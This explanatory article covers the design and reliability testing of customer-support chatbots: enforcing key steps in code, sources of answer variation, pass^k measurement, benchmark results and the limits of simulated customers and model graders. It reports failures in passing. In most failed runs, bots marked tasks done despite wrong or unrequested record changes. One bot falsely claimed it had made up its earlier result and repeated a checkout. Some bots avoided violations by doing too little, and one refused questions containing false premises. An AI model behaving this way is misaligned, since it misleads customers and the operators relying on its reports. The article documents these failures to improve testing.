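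The Swiss telecommunications company Swisscom instead moved away from scripting. In *Chatbot Evolution at Swisscom Customer Support*, Borran explains that the company's conventional chatbot followed predefined paths, which gave the company control but took a lot of work to write for every situation. The new design searches a collection of business scenarios and their solutions, adds the customer's data and has a model write the answer and choose the next action. T-Tech's live test also shows that too much scripting can leave more conversations needing human help, since a trained model closed more conversations on its own than the old scripted bot did.

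### Objections to fixed logic

The most practical objection is that the code takes work to write and maintain. Sankar and colleagues needed 583 lines for 45 rules. Their language model produced a first draft, but people had to review and correct it. Someone also has to update the code whenever the policy changes, or the bot will explain the new rule while the software enforces the old one.

A company can start by converting only the rules for the few actions that move money or reveal personal data, and leave the rest to the model. Language models can also draft the flowcharts quickly. Balaji and colleagues generated ten in less than an hour, although only four passed review. Agreeing on what the procedure should be takes longer, but a company with unclear rules has to do that for any kind of bot.

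A mistake in a procedure becomes more serious when software enforces the procedure. In one of Schabert and Peters's procedures, the rule for escalating a case came before the rule for closing a resolved one, so models escalated cases they should have closed. Models were 14 points less accurate when given one step at a time than when given the full procedure. Correcting the order cut the gap to 4 points. The records of each step made the fault easy to find, but in a real support department, it would have affected customers first.

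Customers also make requests that no flowchart anticipates. Someone halfway through the identity check for a refund may ask whether the shop sells spare lids, then mention a second order. A rigid orchestrator will ask for the verification code again. A better one restricts the bot's actions but not its conversation, so the model can answer the question about lids while the refund stays at the identity step. The guide in *PolicyGuide* keeps a separate position for each open request. Every step should also allow a transfer to a person, because some requests won't fit any path.

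Fixed steps can make conversation stilted too. In one travel booking that Dennis and colleagues tested, the orchestrated bot asked the same question three times before offering any options. The general effect is uncertain, though, because the results varied with the grader. Claude scored the orchestrated conversations 0.16 to 0.42 points lower for naturalness on a five-point scale, while the gap in GPT-4.1's scores was at most 0.06.

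Much of the stiffness comes from asking for information in a fixed order. An orchestrator can instead check which details are still missing and ask only for those. A customer who opens with her order number, the fault and a request for a refund should then only have to confirm her identity.

The objection most likely to grow stronger is that better models need less structure. Dennis and colleagues argue that developers built orchestration tools for models that needed more help. Other results partly support this. In JourneyBench, GPT-4o gained nothing from the orchestrator when everything was in order. In the airline tasks, the guide raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 passed in all four attempts by 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started much higher, gained only 6. None of these experiments tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may need even less help.

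Showing a model one step at a time helps it follow the procedure, and a good enough model may do better without it. But blocking forbidden actions limits the damage when the model gets something wrong. Even a new model that did the identity check in 99.9% of refund conversations would skip it in about five out of 5,000. A few lines of code can prevent those refunds, and that code takes almost no effort to keep, even if a better model rarely triggers it.

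A sensible design for a strong model therefore puts the whole procedure in the prompt, so that the bot can look ahead and answer questions in any order, and uses code to control the actions that matter. The guide costs about $0.40 per conversation in *PolicyGuide*, or $2,000 a month for 5,000 conversations, so it is worth adding only if the bot still skips steps or does them out of order. The company can test whether it still needs the guide with each new model, but it should keep the identity check in code.

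## Testing whether the same question gets the same answer

A demonstration shows that a bot can answer correctly, but not how often it does. A bot that gets any given question right 80% of the time will get through a five-question demonstration without a mistake about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). Presenters also tend to pick familiar questions, word them like the documents, and start over after a bad answer.

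A model that completes a task once may fail when given the same task again. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. The open model Kimi K3 completed 476 of the tasks at least once, so a presenter who could retry could show it succeeding at 94% of them. It completed only 68 tasks, or 13%, on all 20 attempts.

### Why the answers vary

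The same question can get different answers partly because of sampling, the random choice among likely next tokens. A low temperature makes this choice less random, but builders can no longer set it for every model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 rejects the setting. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), DeepSeek's reasoning models accept it but ignore it, and OpenAI's do not support it. OpenAI returns an error if a request to one of these models includes a temperature, but the same request ran normally through the intermediary service OpenRouter. A builder can therefore set the temperature to zero, see no warning and still get ordinary sampling. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports that Google recommends leaving Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0 because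 lower values may make it worse at complex tasks.

Identical requests can get different replies even at a true temperature of zero, when the model always takes the most probable token. Providers process several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round their results, the order can change the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The differences inside a language model are tiny, but *LLM-42* (2026) explains that they carry over from one step of the calculation to the next. If two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

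Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the same multiplication gives identical results a thousand times in a row. Answers vary because the load on the server changes the batch size, the number of requests processed together. According to a summary with the same title on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different completions. After the lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 were the same, although a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. A company that runs its own model can make this change, but one that rents a model usually has no control over the batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sampling, does not help because it leaves the batch effect in place.

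Rephrasing the question adds more variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats with slightly altered inputs at temperature zero. With altered inputs, the number of different outputs as a share of runs rose from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced new text, even with identical input. Both models are small and old, and any change in the text counted as a different output, so many of the differences may have been harmless. But rewording can also change the substance of an answer. In Eliav's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 could find a fact when asked directly but often refused to answer when the question contained a false version of it.

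Document order matters less for strong models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, it had little effect on their average accuracy in English. The average can stay steady even when individual answers change, because some may improve while others get worse. When all the documents are loaded, their order stays the same until somebody edits them, but with search it can change whenever a customer rewords the question.

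The model may also change. A general name such as "gpt-4o" can refer to different versions over time, so *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) recommends using names that include a date. Dated versions are also withdrawn eventually. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the concept inventory researchers could repeat their test at a different temperature, so they had to use its successor. Their repeat therefore changed both the model and the temperature. A company that adjusts its prompt while switching models will have the same difficulty telling which change affected the answers.

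### Measuring repeated success

The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that a bot succeeds at a task in all k independent attempts. If it succeeds with probability p each time, pass^k for that task is p^k. Programming tests often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions and keep one that works, but a support bot's first reply goes straight to the customer.

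Since p is unknown, a tester estimates pass^k from n runs with c successes:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 4, 3,060 of the 4,845 possible groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 63%.

Raising the 90% success rate to the fourth power is simpler and gives 66%, but this method overestimates on average. Suppose the true success rate is 50%, so pass^2 is 25%, and the tester makes two runs. Both succeed a quarter of the time, exactly one succeeds half the time, and neither succeeds a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed success rate gives estimates of 100%, 25% and 0% in these cases, for a weighted average of 37.5%. The formula gives 100%, 0% and 0%, for a weighted average of 25%, which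 is correct.

For a whole test set, the tester calculates pass^k for each task and then averages the results. Averaging the single-run pass rates first and then raising that average to the power k can give a badly wrong figure. In the simulated bank test by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with one form of embedding search scored 24.7% at pass^1 and 13.4% at pass^4. If all 97 tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, pass^4 would have been about 0.4% (0.247 to the fourth power), or less than one task. GPT-5.2 passed 13 tasks all four times because its successes were concentrated in tasks it could do fairly dependably.

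With full loading, successes were much less concentrated in particular tasks. If all tasks had been equally hard, GPT-5.2's pass^2 would have been 1.4% with everything loaded, not far below the actual 2.2%, and 6.1% with the same embedding search, far below the actual 17.0%. The full-loading successes were therefore spread across tasks almost at random. There were few of them, so the comparison is rough. Scattered successes are still a practical problem because the company cannot tell which requests it can safely leave to the bot.

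### What 20 attempts per task reveal

The 507 tasks come from Thinkingbox, a test environment that Microsoft released in August 2026 and later updated. They cover an online shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and internal staff support at an online bank and a consulting firm. The records are invented, but the workflows follow patterns from real support cases. A simulated customer opens with a fixed request and reveals other facts only when the bot asks. After the conversation, software compares the company's database with the one correct final state, and any wrong, missing or extra change fails the run. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the bot's final message.

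The table shows the average success rate for five of the models, and how many tasks each one completed in all, some or none of its 20 attempts.

| Model | Average success | All 20 | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

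GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average completion rate, but they would cause a company different problems. Astra completed 231 tasks every time and never completed 147, so a careful tester could identify most of the tasks it always fails and give them to staff. Kimi K3's results varied on 408 tasks, and testing each task only once would have misclassified many of them.

The table also shows that a company replacing GPT-5.4 with the newer GPT-6 Astra would have gained 103 tasks that the bot always completes, but more than tripled the number it never completes. GPT-6 Astra's low average may be partly due to the test's cap of 4,096 tokens per response, which can cut off a model that reasons at length. The models also ran at a temperature of 1.0 where that setting was available, and the simulated customer's later messages varied from run to run.

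This kind of inconsistency can occur without long inputs. No policy in Thinkingbox was longer than 3,700 words, and the model typically received 12,000 to 41,000 tokens per call, including tool results and the conversation. A company can therefore cut most of its documentation and still have a chatbot that handles the same request correctly on some attempts and fails on others.

Most failures were hard to see from the conversation. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 85% of them, the bot ended by marking the task as done, with no open question to the customer. In 67%, it had also used a tool that changes records, and its last tool call had returned no explicit error. But about 78% of the failed runs left a wrong value in a database record, 43% made a change that nobody had asked for, and 25% left out a required change.

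### Higher scores on shorter tasks

In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Salesforce researchers Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) found much higher success rates. They tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks in areas such as retail, payments, travel and customer support. Each task has a contract, a list of checks on the bot's actions, their order, its replies and the final records. Each system fully met between 64% and 84% of the contracts in a single run. Claude Opus 5 averaged 83% over three runs, compared with 66.5% in Thinkingbox.

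The tasks were shorter, which probably explains part of the difference. The contracts list fewer than two required actions per task on average, compared with four to nine in Thinkingbox, depending on the business. The software also sorted each customer message by topic and gave the model only the instructions and tools for that topic, much as an orchestrator does. The test had no version without this sorting, so its effect is unknown. Customer support was the hardest area by far, averaging 56% across the sixteen systems.

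Results varied between runs here too. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system, averaged 85.5% over three runs but completed only 78.2% of the tasks all three times. It passed 480 tasks in both the second and third runs, so a team comparing only the totals would have missed that 15 tasks went from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass.

### Building a test for one company

The test questions should come from real conversation logs, with personal data removed. Sampling each kind of question in proportion to how often customers ask it shows how the bot will do on an ordinary day. The company should also test rare questions where a mistake would be expensive, and report those results separately so they don't distort the average. Someone who knows the policy should write down the correct outcome for each question before anyone sees the bot's replies. It also helps to hold back some questions, since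 a builder who keeps adjusting the prompt to pass the same 60 will eventually fit it to those questions.

Each question needs several wordings, including short messages with typing errors, everyday words that do not appear in the documents and questions that assume something false. Running every wording more than once separates the effect of wording from random variation. Here are illustrative results for three questions, with five wordings each and four runs per wording:

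| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty period | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 20/20 |
| Cancellation fee | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 16/20 |
| Refund after dispatch | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 16/20 |

The bot succeeds 80% of the time on both the fee question and the refund. It fails on the fee question only with one wording, perhaps because customers use a term missing from the rule, and adding that term may fix it. It occasionally fails on the refund however the customer asks, so the company might have software enforce the step that goes wrong.

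Facts, steps and wording should have separate scores because they fail for different reasons. In a refund conversation, software can compare every amount in the reply with the order, confirm from the tool log that the identity check came first, and search the reply for the required sentence. It should also look for changes that nobody requested. The software should check the reply as well as the records, because in 477 of Thinkingbox's tasks a bot could issue the correct refund, tell the customer the wrong amount and still pass.

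The test also needs a separate score for whether the bot finished the job. CRM-Agent-Bench has 165 tasks whose contracts prohibit certain actions or changes. Bots avoided everything prohibited in 91% of runs but fully met the contract in only 67%. Nemotron Super 3, one of the weakest systems, avoided prohibited actions most often, in 95% of runs. A bot can avoid violations partly by doing too little, so a company that counts only violations may choose the wrong bot.

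To locate a fault, the tester runs the same questions with full loading and with the gold documents. Repeated runs make the comparison more informative:

| Full loading | Gold documents | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | Always right | A look-alike or outdated passage in the other documents |
| Sometimes wrong | Always right | The amount of surrounding text, or wordings that match the rule poorly |
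| Always wrong | Always wrong | The rule itself, a habit from training or a mistake in the expected answer |
| Sometimes wrong | Sometimes wrong | A rule that is open to interpretation, or a step that software should enforce |

If the bot does better with all the documentation loaded than with only the gold documents, the tester has probably left a necessary document out of the gold set.

The company should rerun the test after every change to the documents, the prompt or the model, and record the dated version of each. If it changes one thing at a time, it can tell which change caused a difference. Some results will change even when nothing else has, as the 30 switched tasks show, so the company should first run the old version twice to see how many switches to expect by chance. If six questions out of 60 normally switch and eight switch after an edit, the edit has probably done little.

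Asking sixty questions in five wordings, with four runs of each wording, makes 1,200 conversations. If each conversation takes ten model calls with a cached knowledge base the size of the simulated bank's, including the documents costs about $470 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. The staff time to write and check the expected outcomes is likely to cost more.

### How many runs are enough

A bot that passes every run of a test can still have a nonzero failure rate. If it fails each run with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence. That rate is approximately 3/n, or about 1% for 300 runs.

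| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures in 5,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 696 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 291 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 148 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

If the test finds failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate rises. Three failures in 300 runs is an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

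The calculation assumes independent runs that resemble real conversations. Running each of 30 questions ten times does not give 300 independent runs, because a bot that handles a question well once will probably do so again. Even if it passes all 30 questions every time, it could still fail on 9.5% of the kinds of question customers ask, since the test sampled only 30 of them. Adding questions is therefore usually more useful than repeating the same ones. Repeats are most useful for the few procedures where a single failure is serious.

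Small improvements are also hard to detect. A tester needs about 680 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that a change has raised the success rate from 85% to 90%. Using the same questions for both versions reduces this number because differences in difficulty cancel out. A company that tries 20 questions before and after an edit can detect a severe drop in the success rate, but it cannot distinguish a slight improvement from chance.

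### Simulated customers and automatic graders

Few companies can have people hold 1,200 test conversations after every edit, so a language model usually plays the customer. The simulated customer can make mistakes that change the result. In one run that Banerjee and colleagues describe, it only wanted the status of an order. The bot, Grok 4.6, asked for a PIN that was not part of the task, and the simulated customer made one up. The bot tried it 18 times. It also looked up the order and found the status "Delivered", but it never told the customer, and the run timed out.

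Thinkingbox's simulated customer is instructed not to invent facts and to copy names and numbers exactly. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 check 19,390 of its messages, and the two models flagged 6.3% for contradictions or unsupported claims that mattered to the task. Two people reviewed 60 of the flagged messages, and each confirmed only about half. They found nothing wrong with 60 unflagged ones. The share of flagged messages ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2, so mistakes by the simulated customer may put some bots at a disadvantage.

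Thinkingbox's simulated customers are also more helpful than real ones, because they stay cooperative, keep the same goal and don't misremember details. In *PersonaChatBench*, customers who gave up early lowered the share of completed cases by 7 percentage points, and a test without such customers will miss that loss. A company can use its logs to write more difficult customers, and should have staff read a sample of the simulated conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer. The best check on whether the simulation was realistic is still to have people review a random sample of conversations from the first weeks of live use.

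Language models often grade the replies as well, and they miss errors. In another CRM-Agent-Bench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly processed a $15.50 payment and credited the customer with 155 loyalty points. When the simulated customer pressed for details the bot did not have, the bot claimed it had made up its earlier result, and it later ran the entire checkout again. The grading model found no contradiction in the replies. The run failed only because software found 310 loyalty points in the account. For four systems examined in detail, grading the replies alone would have overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

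The check of Thinkingbox's customers also gives a rough idea of how well strong models grade. On 120 messages, the two human reviewers agreed with each other 95% of the time before they settled their differences. GPT-5.6 Sol matched their final verdict on 77% of the messages and Claude Opus 5 on 80%. Having the two models debate the cases they disagreed on did not help, as the result matched the reviewers' verdict on 78%. Half of the messages had been flagged, so the sample was harder to grade than an ordinary one.

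Software should therefore grade everything it can, leaving a grading model to judge questions such as whether a reply promises something the policy does not allow. CRM-Agent-Bench requires its grading model to quote the words that support each verdict, and software checks that the quotation appears in the conversation. Before relying on a grading model, a company can have two people label about 100 real replies and compare their verdicts with the model's. The sample size calculation should then include the model's error rate. If the model misses a fifth of all failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2% after 300 runs with no reported failures.
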